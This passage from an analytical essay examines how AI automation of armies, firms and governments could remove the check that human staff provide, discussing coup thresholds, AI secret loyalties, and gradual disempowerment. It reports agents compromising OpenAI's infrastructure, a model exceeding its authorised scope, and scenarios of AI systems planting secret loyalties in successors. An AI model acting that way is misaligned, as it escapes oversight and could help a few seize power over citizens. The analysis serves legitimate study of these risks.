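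Roff considered the objection that leaders need large bureaucracies staffed by people. She accepted that this had always been true, but replied that "we have never yet seen a system of oppression like this". Kulveit and colleagues made nearly the same point about implicit alignment nine years later. Roff's argument supports the repackaging charge because it relies on shrinking the winning coalition, a variable already in the theory. She also warned that the outcome would depend on the regime and its access to resources and foreign aid, and that people might eventually rise up anyway.

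A commenter on the post suggested that automation could matter much earlier. Robots that still required human supervision would reduce the number of loyal people a regime needed, and those people would be easier to watch.

### How much automation is enough

Suppose a ruler facing mass protests needs 60% of her force to carry out her orders. Machines make up a share a of the force and always obey. Each human member refuses with probability q, independently of the others. If the force is large, she holds on when

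a + (1 − a)(1 − q) ≥ 0.6

If a ruler needs 60% of her force to stay in power and each soldier has a 50% chance of refusing, a force without machines gives her only 50% and she falls. With 20% automation, the machines provide 20% and half of the soldiers provide another 40%, which is just enough. If every soldier refuses, she needs 60% automation.

| Chance that each soldier refuses | Automated share at which the ruler holds on |
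|---|---|
| 40% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% |

The soldiers therefore lose the ability to stop her well before full automation. When machines make up 60% of the force, she can survive even if every human soldier refuses. Staffing figures can be misleading because an army that is still mostly human may already be unable to stop a ruler if its soldiers were only moderately likely to refuse.

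In the formula, machines are soldiers who never refuse, so replacing the same share of the army with devoted followers would give the same result. Either substitution changes a parameter, and rulers have long used the second. McMahon and Slantchev mention Saddam Hussein, who recruited heavily for his security forces from his own minority, Iraq's Sunni Arabs. Unlike the supply of devoted followers, the supply of machines does not depend on how many people like the ruler.

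The result also depends on the soldiers deciding separately. Suppose instead that they talk to one another and all make the same choice, with a 50% chance that they all refuse. The ruler then falls half the time until machines make up 60% of the force. Below 20% automation this improves her chances, because she would certainly have fallen if the soldiers had decided separately. But soldiers who can coordinate keep some power to stop her for much longer as automation increases, which gives a ruler who is automating her army a reason to keep units apart. McMahon and Slantchev list obstacles to communication between units among the usual methods of preventing coups.

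The 60% is an assumption too, and the true figure depends on what the rest of the force does. Soldiers often side with whoever they expect to win, so a minority can prevail if everyone else waits. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview by Filan, Davidson suggested that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of a force if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. With a threshold of 10%, the formula requires at most 10% automation, even if every soldier refuses, and none if each soldier has at least a 10% chance of obeying. Refusal alone is then a weak safeguard, because the outcome depends on whether anyone would act against the plotter.

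Automation can also work against the ruler. If the machines are built to refuse illegal orders and do so reliably, only the share (1 − a)(1 − q) of the force carries out an illegal crackdown. Even if every soldier obeys, the ruler falls once machines make up more than 40% of the force. Whether automation weakens or strengthens the check therefore depends on how the machines respond to illegal orders and who decides that response.

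### Who controls the machines

In the example, once machines make up more than 40% of the force, the ruler can't reach 60% without them, even if every soldier is loyal. Whoever can disable the machines therefore has a veto over her, a power that soldiers used to share. Once machines make up 60% of the force, anyone who can direct all of them no longer needs soldiers.

These people may include commanders, the engineers who update the software, and the managers of the company that built it. The guardianship dilemma then applies to them. The ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model would look for a supplier with much to lose if she fell, just as she would pick a general from a privileged group. She might also limit what the machines could do, though this would weaken her defence. Paine's argument also applies, since a company that expects to sell to the next government has little reason to keep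 the machines running for this one.

The number of people who share control of an AI army matters as much as their motives. Suppose ten people each independently have a 50% chance of refusing to take part in an illegal crackdown. If the army acts only when all ten agree, the chance that it acts is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. If any one of them can activate it alone, the chance is about 999 in 1,000. An army of human soldiers doesn't have to decide in advance how many people must agree, because no single person can make all its members act.

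The existing theory fits the new arrangement less well if the ruler does not know whom the machines obey. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, she can see how much the general benefits from the existing order, and their proof that she can prevent coups relies on this. Davidson and his co-authors describe AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the army but follow someone outside its chain of command. They think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. If that company had already replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems, he could have those systems pass the loyalty on to every later generation without anyone else knowing. The army's tests might come too late, since the loyalty could be in place long before the army bought any of the systems.

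This is a scope change, because the proof that a well-informed ruler avoids coups no longer holds. Human generals have also concealed their ambitions, and political scientists already study agents whose motives are hidden. Scott Gehlbach describes a model in which the agent himself is the threat, the ruler may decide not to recruit one, and the agent may later become the ruler. But a disloyal general still has to recruit other people, any of whom may give him away. If one hidden instruction governs every machine, there are no accomplices to report it. Theories that explain defection by each soldier's own choice therefore have no mechanism for this case. McMahon and Slantchev's model does allow a single decision to turn the whole army, because it leaves out the soldiers.

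Davidson and his co-authors recommend that armies buy AI systems from several independent suppliers, and that no one person should direct enough of them to stage a coup. Rulers have long done something similar by maintaining rival armed forces that watch each other. If three suppliers each provide a third of a fully automated force and a coup requires 60% of it, no supplier can act alone, although any two together could. If a coup requires only 10% because the other machines would do nothing, each supplier could act alone. Dividing the contracts then helps only if the remaining systems would actively oppose an illegal takeover, which means authorizing machines to use force against their own side.

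## How far human staff are being removed

The human-staffing assumption becomes false only if institutions do without people, and most available figures measure something weaker. A firm can use AI without changing who does what, hand a task to software but keep the person who did it, or abolish the job. Only the last removes people from the institution, although those who remain may lose influence when software takes over their tasks.

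### Firms

The broadest official US figures come from a Census Bureau survey sent to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 24.6% of firms were using AI in the survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over six recent surveys.

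Willison also explains that older figures are hard to compare with these because the Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and since then it has asked about use in any business function. The share of large firms reporting AI use rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, probably in large part because of the new wording. Since 19 October 2026, following a presidential order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which may again make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

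A firm that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot counts as much in this survey as a firm that automated its claims department. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, covers November 2025 to January 2026 in more detail. About 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help workers with their tasks, and 2% of firms made AI-related job cuts. But firms that used AI in more of their functions were more likely to report cuts, so that share may rise as firms use AI more widely.

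*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people that asked about AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out several steps of work on their own. Among respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation had begun scaling up its use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

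Job losses have lagged behind expectations. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Now 39% expect one in the coming year. The 14% is well above the Census figure, perhaps because McKinsey's respondents more often work for large companies. Small businesses look more like the Census sample. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had taken its small-business course, in which 6% of owners using AI had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added some.

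Headcounts may not show how much work has moved from people to AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they take effect, and the company used them to measure output. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI, and the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

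Some of that rise may have had other causes, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of other developers at the company whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate, a cautious one, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They treat this result as an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its staff's spending on it.

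AI did not shrink this company's pool of programmers. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while output per developer roughly doubled, so the number of people submitting changes must have grown by about half. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests with no human reviewer rose about ninefold.

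People still reviewed more changes in total than before, about 211 compared with 89 on the same scale, but a growing proportion of their reviews were approvals without comment. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, so the lighter reviews did no obvious harm. He and colleagues caution that the reversal rate misses defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

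### The companies that build AI

If any employer is close to doing without human staff, it should be a company that develops AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates its own research work on a six-level scale designed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the company's AI research and development was at this level in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

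These are Anthropic's own figures, and Claude did the rating. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the score would be too high. Outsiders may eventually be able to check it, since Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

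OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agents running for every eight hours a person worked. Running time does not measure output, because one researcher can run several agents at once and discard most of what they produce. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

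People also intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure is also self-reported, and it is approximate because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out uncertain cases. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to release a system, and that high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. Both companies have handed a great deal of work to AI, but neither company's measure counts abolished jobs.

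### Governments and armies

Comparable evidence about governments and armies is scarce. The Census survey covers businesses. A fall in the number of officials or soldiers does not show that software replaced them, since a ministry may cut staff to save money and an army may shrink because too few people enlist. To find out, a researcher would have to follow particular jobs and see who or what does the work now.

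Bovens and Zouridis studied Dutch public offices, where conventional software replaced case managers long before today's AI. Governments can also reverse such replacement, as Australia began to do when it promised more human staff after Robodebt.

In armies, most of the evidence is about the automation of tasks, not the removal of posts. Many drones and other weapons already have fully automated modes for engaging targets, according to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. But a weapon that fires automatically still needs people to maintain and deploy it, and a remotely piloted drone has a crew on the ground. Forethought's scenario requires robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, although robots would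 first have to become much more capable. No army is automated today, so theories of armies with human soldiers still describe every army that exists, but this doesn't refute a forecast about future robots.

### Whether the work moves or disappears

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* also makes the main argument against expecting institutions without people. It starts from the economic distinction between substitutes and complements. A substitute does the same job more cheaply, while a complement becomes more valuable when something else gets cheaper. When bread gets cheaper, for example, people buy more butter and jam. Cars replaced horses but also created work for road builders, mechanics and petrol stations. Computers took over calculation, and industries grew up to design, repair and regulate them.

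The article's military example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American project of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Designers would have to guess what enemy weapons and decoys looked like, and they could never test the system under realistic conditions. Ordinary military software became dependable only because people kept repairing it in the field. Parnas described how the navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and how trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

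The article extends this reasoning to modern AI, which learns best from plentiful data and repeated practice in a stable setting. Wars are rare, and enemies try to be unpredictable. Armies that want to use AI would therefore have to add data, procedures and administration to create the more orderly conditions it needs. An automated army might then employ fewer infantry and many more analysts and engineers, in which case the human-staffing assumption would still hold.

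The results of He and colleagues fit this account, since human reviewing increased when AI took over the writing. The weakness in the argument is that AI may take over the complementary jobs too. Agents can now do some of the repair work that Parnas thought only people could do. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now come to the sessions where colleagues help them fix their experiments, because they ask agents first. One team has stopped holding the sessions and spends the time on other improvements, so its members have moved to new work a second time. It is unclear how often people will be able to keep moving to new work in this way.

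Even if the work moves to new support jobs, the people doing it may not be able to restrain anyone. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an analyst who labels images for a targeting system may never learn about the crowd. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument depends on who directs the force, and many support jobs could exist without giving anyone a veto. In the threshold example, a ruler who needed 60% of her force no longer needed any soldier's obedience once machines made up that share, however many people supported them.

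The number of staff also matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Suppose that each employee who knows of a serious crime has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If there are 10,000 employees and all of them know, somebody will almost certainly report it, but with only 100 employees the chance is about 10%.

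The people who remain also need time to review the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers over 2,000 public code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for changes with such traces was lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before such AI tools were in use, so AI cannot fully explain their low rate.

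Anthropic uses AI for most of the checking of agents' work. Each week an automated system flags about 100,000 records for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Whoever configures the system decides what people see, though filtering may be a sensible use of their limited attention. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, some of the company's engineers worry that they may become less able to supervise Claude's work. Losing that ability would weaken the human check even if every engineer kept their job.

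### Whether AI staff obey

The strongest claims about automated states and armies assume that AI staff will do whatever their owner orders. Current systems sometimes do things that nobody ordered, as in the intrusion into Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used to train them. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

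Such failures seem rare relative to the amount of work agents do. Anthropic's monitoring system examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That still comes to over 21,000 blocked decisions, though some may have been harmless mistakes or false alarms.

Disobedience of this kind makes AI staff less attractive to a ruler, who would be delegating to staff whose aims she does not know. This gives her a reason to keep human staff for longer, much as OpenAI held back its model. The delay may be short, however. When OpenAI restricted work on an earlier model, Astra, in August, the computing power it used for models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

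These failures do little to protect the public. Soldiers who refuse to shoot often do so because they sympathise with the people they are ordered to shoot, which is why their disobedience can restrain a government. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers has also disobeyed, but not to protect anyone the order would have harmed. Unreliable AI staff could still carry out most of a ruler's illegal orders. Current evidence therefore counts against the claim that AI staff are perfectly loyal, but it does not show that they would restrain a government as human staff can.

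Developers can try to build such a check deliberately. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It directs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The company's reasoning resembles the argument about implicit alignment, since it wants Claude's refusal to provide part of the check that human refusal provided.

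If models follow such rules reliably, automation need not remove the check. But under the constitution, Claude should object openly and not resist by deception or sabotage. Open objection would not stop the plotter Davidson described, who needs only a small part of the army. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, so a military version might not have the same rules.

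A rule that covers only illegal orders would leave another gap. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system, and its managers reject ethical limits on the system because they think the limits would reduce productivity. The system refuses illegal instructions but accepts legal but unethical ones, which could include building secret loyalties into its successor. Forethought recommends that several independent groups test whether models follow their rules.

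Even if a rule requiring AI systems to refuse certain orders works, whoever controls their training can remove the refusal from every copy at once. No single office can remove human staff's reluctance to obey in this way, although that reluctance is unreliable.

The idea that AI agents will be perfectly loyal is a forecast about what developers will be able to build, and companies have strong commercial reasons to pursue something close to it. A customer who buys an agent to do its accounts wants the agent to stay within its instructions, and OpenAI cannot easily sell a model that doesn't. Making a model better at this would also make it more useful to a ruler who wants no refusals, unless its instructions exclude unlawful orders and she cannot change them.

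## What has been predicted, and whether it is new

No institution has yet lost all its human staff, so forecasts about such institutions can't be tested directly, but they can be compared with what older theories led people to expect.

### Lakatos's test

Lakatos observed that scientists can almost always save a theory from awkward evidence by adding another assumption. In 1970 he proposed that such a change counts as progress only if the new theory predicts something the old one did not, and at least some of the new predictions come true. One of his examples was Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to work out that a comet would return around the end of 1758. It did, 16 years after Halley died. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxists, who had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised country and found reasons afterwards for why it happened in Russia.

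Elie Zahar, a philosopher who worked with Lakatos, later argued that a known fact can also support a theory, as long as the theorist did not use it to build the theory. By that rule, the record of oil states cannot confirm the gradual disempowerment thesis, because its proponents used that record to build part of their argument.

A prediction about institutions without human staff is borrowed if it applies an older theory's result by analogy, derived if it follows from dropping the human-staffing assumption, and asserted if its author gives neither argument. A borrowed prediction may well be true, but only a derived one can help the claim about staff pass Lakatos's test.

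### States that live on AI profits

The forecast that a state funded by AI profits will neglect its citizens applies an argument that political scientists had already made about oil. Only the displacement of workers is specific to AI. Kulveit and colleagues support the forecast with the example of rentier states, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the reasoning.

The evidence on oil is disputed. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. He suggested that low taxes reduce the demand for representation and that oil money pays for security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil exporters might have been undemocratic for older reasons. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make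 them less democratic. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the analogy with oil states applies mainly where the government collects most of the AI money. Where private companies keep the profits, the closer parallel is an oil country before nationalisation, and the danger comes more from the companies than from the treasury. The token tax is meant to give citizens a share before governments lose interest in them. But it would also make the state more dependent on AI revenue, which is what rentier-state theorists warn about. The tax's supporters therefore have to explain what would protect the citizens' share later.

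The forecast is also vague about how citizens would live. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", which is wrong about the two Gulf states. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, expects rulers to provide a baseline of services, as Gulf governments do, and suggests that such autocracies might be the most stable of all. We cannot use living standards to test the forecast if it fits both poverty and comfort.

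Norway was already a well-established democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one. Much of the evidence for the oil effect comes from dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, so it offers limited support for a forecast about established democracies.

Dropping the assumption that institutions are staffed by humans leads to the bolder prediction that an automated state would treat its citizens worse than an oil state with the same finances, though no one can yet say how much worse.

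### The vote without workers or conscripts

Von Knebel reviews theories of why democracies arose and lasted, and asks whether large-scale automation would remove the causes they identify. According to one theory, governments that needed millions of willing soldiers had to offer something in return, and the vote was more credible than a promise of money because voters could keep enforcing it. Most European laws on universal suffrage were passed around the time of major wars. If drones replace conscripts, governments no longer need this bargain.

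Later history gives some reason for doubt. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960, the United States in 1973 and Germany in 2011, and none of them took the vote away. Mass armies may explain how people gained the vote but not why they keep it. Or governments may still have depended on citizens as workers and taxpayers, in which case losing every kind of dependence at once could have a different effect. No democracy has been in that position, so the historical record can't settle the question.

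A second theory in the review is that industrialists accepted democracy partly because they needed educated workers. Von Knebel notes a weakness in this theory. A single factory owner gains little from supporting schooling, because its benefits arrive decades later and go to all employers. He thinks the democratic advantage that automation is most likely to remove is the ability to use scattered information. Democracies have been better at this than centralised dictatorships, but AI could let a central government process far more of that information.

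These arguments are mostly borrowed, since each takes an existing theory of what causes democracy and supposes that the cause disappears. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, starts from similar theories but is more hopeful. Even under "full automation", in which production employs nobody, he thinks a full democratic crisis in rich countries is unlikely. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 a head, a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none above $10,000. Boix also expects elections to push governments to respond, since politicians who ignore the victims of automation risk losing office.

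However, every rich democracy in that record had human staff and a population that mostly lived on wages, so the figures can't be used to tell whether income protects democracy by itself or only along with those conditions. Boix also cautions that elections help only if politicians stay accountable, and that the owners of AI may use their money to prevent that. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012.

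The two also disagree about whether AI wealth can move. Boix argued in earlier work that the rich tolerate democracy more easily if they can take their assets abroad, because that limits how much a majority can tax them. He thinks digital know-how is highly mobile, which would favour democracy. Von Knebel suspects that data and computing power may be harder to move, like oil. Because know-how crosses borders much more easily than a data centre, the same theory gives opposite forecasts depending on which one generates the profits.

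Neither gives a date for democratic decline. Von Knebel says only that people should watch for signs of it over the next five to ten years, when he thinks large-scale automation is particularly likely. Such signs will be hard to interpret because 42 countries were already becoming more autocratic in 2023. A 2021 version of the argument relies partly on the fact that nearly all states were dictatorships for five thousand years. It gives about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live under democracy.

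### Coups in established democracies

The clearest case of a derived prediction is the forecast by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that a small group could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. On Boix's figures, an income above $10,000 a head protects a country almost completely from coups. Davidson and his co-authors expect that protection to fail even if the country stays rich, its laws remain the same and its citizens still support democracy. The only change needed is in who does the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and whom they obey.

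A competent user of Boix's theory would therefore get the outcome wrong by assuming human staff, and this is the kind of novelty Lakatos asked for. The prediction looks less new beside the theory of the guardianship dilemma, which already includes the cost of organising a coup, or beside the threshold result, in which machines act like soldiers who never refuse. So whether it counts as progress depends on which older theory a critic treats as its predecessor. The prediction also has no date, since the scenario begins only once AI systems surpass the best human experts.

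In most of these scenarios, a few people end up with more power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether the thesis contains a separate danger in which all humans lose power. Its author has not heard of a scenario that disempowers everyone without relying on misaligned AI and is as plausible as a coup or a power-seeking AI. The author does find one version interesting, in which AI systems are moderately misaligned but do not seek power.

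This criticism concerns the most distinctive part of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think rulers and owners could lose power along with everyone else, which rentier-state theory does not predict. But their prediction needs another premise besides the absence of human staff. An owner whose AI systems did exactly what she wanted would remain in charge. She would lose control only if the systems had other aims, if she could not check their work, or if competitors forced her to follow advice she did not understand.

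### Formal models and dated forecasts

Several writers in 2026 have tried to make the thesis more exact. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that respond to visible crises and neglect slow structural risks. This crowds out reasoning about long-term consequences, institutions lose the capacity to recover, and outdated preferences become fixed. Sahoo models these processes as linked equations and shows by simulation that they can reinforce one another, but the simulation does not show that real governments behave this way. The process also starts with a shortage of attention, which governments with human staff already have, so the result is not evidence about the human-staffing assumption.

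Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there is no widely accepted way to measure the erosion of human decision-making. They model decisions in terms of coalitions, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how individual preferences combine into group decisions.

A standard voting example shows what such an approach can measure. Suppose a committee of seven people decides by majority, and each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. One member's vote decides the outcome when the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 of 64 cases, or 31%. Now suppose copies of one AI system, which always vote alike, replace three of the members. The copies decide the outcome unless the four remaining people all vote the same way, so they decide it in 14 of 16 cases, or 88%. Each remaining person's chance of deciding it falls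 to 12.5%.

Three members of a political party who vote together would have the same effect, and scholars of voting have studied such blocs for decades. AI changes this part of the problem only in degree, although copies of an AI may form blocs far more often than people do.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) is closer to what Lakatos wanted, though it concerns people's skills instead of institutions. Its model assumes that people need some existing ability to learn, learn by practising, and forget what they do not use. It predicts that skills will hold up as AI improves, then collapse once AI passes a critical level of about 0.85 in the model's units. It also predicts that occasional AI failures will strengthen skills by making people practise, and that doing 20% of tasks without AI will preserve most skills. Researchers could test the last two predictions in workplaces now. If they are true,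 they would also help to explain why Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be hard to reverse, since a government cannot return to human officials if nobody is left who knows the work.

That predicted collapse fits poorly with the word "gradual", as does the result of Imas and colleagues that a small improvement in AI coordination can eliminate human-staffed firms all at once. A society could lose its human staff suddenly after years of little apparent change, and the thesis does not currently specify which pattern to expect.

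An earlier warning sign may come from work that people still do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win business through efficiency, but their output expresses different values from that of people working alone, important work could drift away from human values while employment barely changes. Researchers could check this by giving the same tasks to teams with and without AI assistants. Finding such a difference in values would support the worry about lost influence, but it would also show that institutions can drift while people still staff them.

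Some forecasts come with dates or probabilities. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* uses a simulation to conclude that the time for intervention runs out around 2027. It also gives a probability above 50% that current trends lead by default to stable autocracy. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar outcome as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely extreme (*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, 2025). These estimates differ greatly, but events in 2027 may not show which is right, because no one can observe the moment when it becomes too late to intervene. The 2027 forecast would be testable if it specified a measure, such as a particular tax or antitrust law, that legislatures could pass before 2027 but not after.

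| Prediction | Kind | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States funded by AI profits neglect their citizens | Borrowed | None | A state draws most of its revenue from AI for a decade while holding fair elections and improving public services |
| Automation undermines democracy | Mostly borrowed | Signs within 5–10 years | Highly automated democracies decline no more often than similar, less automated ones |
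| Small groups can stage coups in rich democracies | Derived | None | Armies automate under a single command, and plots still fail for lack of human accomplices |
| Rulers and owners lose control as well | Asserted, unless AI aims or competition explain it | None | Owners of highly automated institutions can still reverse decisions they dislike |
| Time to intervene runs out | Asserted | About 2027 | Nothing, until the forecast names a measure that would no longer be possible |

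Kulveit and colleagues suggest some things to monitor, including AI's share of the economy, but they attach no dates or thresholds. Monitoring would also require a baseline. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the thesis depends on an accurate measure of how well institutions serve people now. If a government already ignores most of its citizens, they have less influence to lose to automation, and a researcher who assumed otherwise could blame AI for an old problem.

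### Who dropped the assumption first

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon asked in 1960 whether machines would manage the corporation. He expected machines to be technically able to perform every human function in an organisation within about 25 years. He still expected organisations to employ people, because employers would divide the work between people and machines by comparative advantage. Simon wrote mainly about work and management, and did not ask whether an institution with no human staff would still serve people.

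Others came closer to that question. Boix quotes the economist James Meade, who warned in 1964 about an economy owned by "a limited number of exceedingly wealthy property owners". In 1995 Charles Dunlap wrote that advanced weapons would make large numbers of soldiers irrelevant. Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk argued in 2016 that elites might see less reason to support democracy if they no longer needed citizens to staff factories or fight wars. Heather Roff argued the same year that autonomous weapons could free rulers from having to reward their soldiers.

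People usually cite Korinek and Stiglitz's 2017 paper for its forecast about wages, but the two also speculated in it about a Malthusian future, in which AI systems compete with people for scarce resources and drive up prices until people can no longer afford to live. The economy they describe can run without workers, and they treat the result as a threat to human survival. Boix also mentions the security forces, writing in 2021 that a government may one day have a "completely 'robotized' police force". But he devotes only one sentence to this before turning to surveillance, and does not work out what follows when police cannot refuse an order.

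Before 2025, several people had dropped the assumption of human staffing for particular institutions. Kulveit and colleagues brought these cases together, named the common premise and argued that losses of human influence in one system speed up losses in the others. This last claim can produce new predictions, for example that automating a country's firms will make its government less responsive even if no official loses a job. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate the size or timing of such effects.

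### The request for a model that fails

Early in 2026, one of the thesis's proponents made the complaint about economics in more detail. Models of a world with advanced AI, on this account, quietly assume that:

- only people consume
- people's preferences are fairly stable
- a state enforces property rights
- economic agents are separate and countable
- there is a clear line between labour, which nobody can own, and capital, which people can

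AI might change people's preferences, property rights and the state. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants by pointing out consequences or offering new experiences, and AI systems that understand the world much better than adults do might influence adults in the same way. Property is often an entry in a database that a state is willing to enforce, so an economic model that assumes property rights also assumes a state that enforces them.

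The most concrete example is that comparative advantage does little to protect wages when owners can copy AI workers. The proponent calculated that a person's pay could fall to one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage without contradicting the theorem. In practice it might then fall to zero, because no employer would spend a minute explaining a task to someone whose work is worth a tenth of a cent an hour.

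The proponent also warned that unexamined assumptions add up. Suppose a forecast takes the more likely side on ten questions, each time with a 60% chance of being right, and any one error would reverse the conclusion. The chance that the forecast holds is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the ten answers are independent and that any one error reverses the conclusion, and economists would dispute both assumptions for most models.

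A sympathetic reader asked for clear examples of economic models whose conclusions fail once AI systems consume goods or influence people's preferences. The reader noted that predictions of explosive growth or a falling labour share do not seem to depend on whether AI does either. The proponent named Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and put the chance that their central assumptions would hold at about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, respectively.

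Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years, which he gets by multiplying the share of tasks it affects, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4%. Someone who expects AI to do nearly everything will reject the first number, and the approximation would also fail for changes that large. But that dispute is about how capable AI will become, and economists can have it without mentioning who staffs institutions. Trammell already assumes that machines could replace labour, so his work is a poor example of economists forgetting that possibility. A critic can question whether the owners of capital would keep their property in such a world, but that doesn't provide a model in which they lose it.

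The reply did not mention a better example, Ely and Szentes's model, in which mutant machines take over the economy. The reader was right that growth forecasts can still be correct in such an outcome, since output can rise without limit while people get none of it. But many readers also conclude from such forecasts, whether or not the economist says so, that growth makes people better off, and that conclusion would be wrong.

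### What happens if people resist

Jedlička objects that the scenarios in Kulveit and colleagues' paper leave out opposition, and include feedback that makes each loss of influence worse but none that slows the process. If workers lose their jobs and blame AI, some will strike, vote for restrictions or sabotage equipment, as English textile workers did in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to restrict the use of AI. Jedlička adds that today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites.

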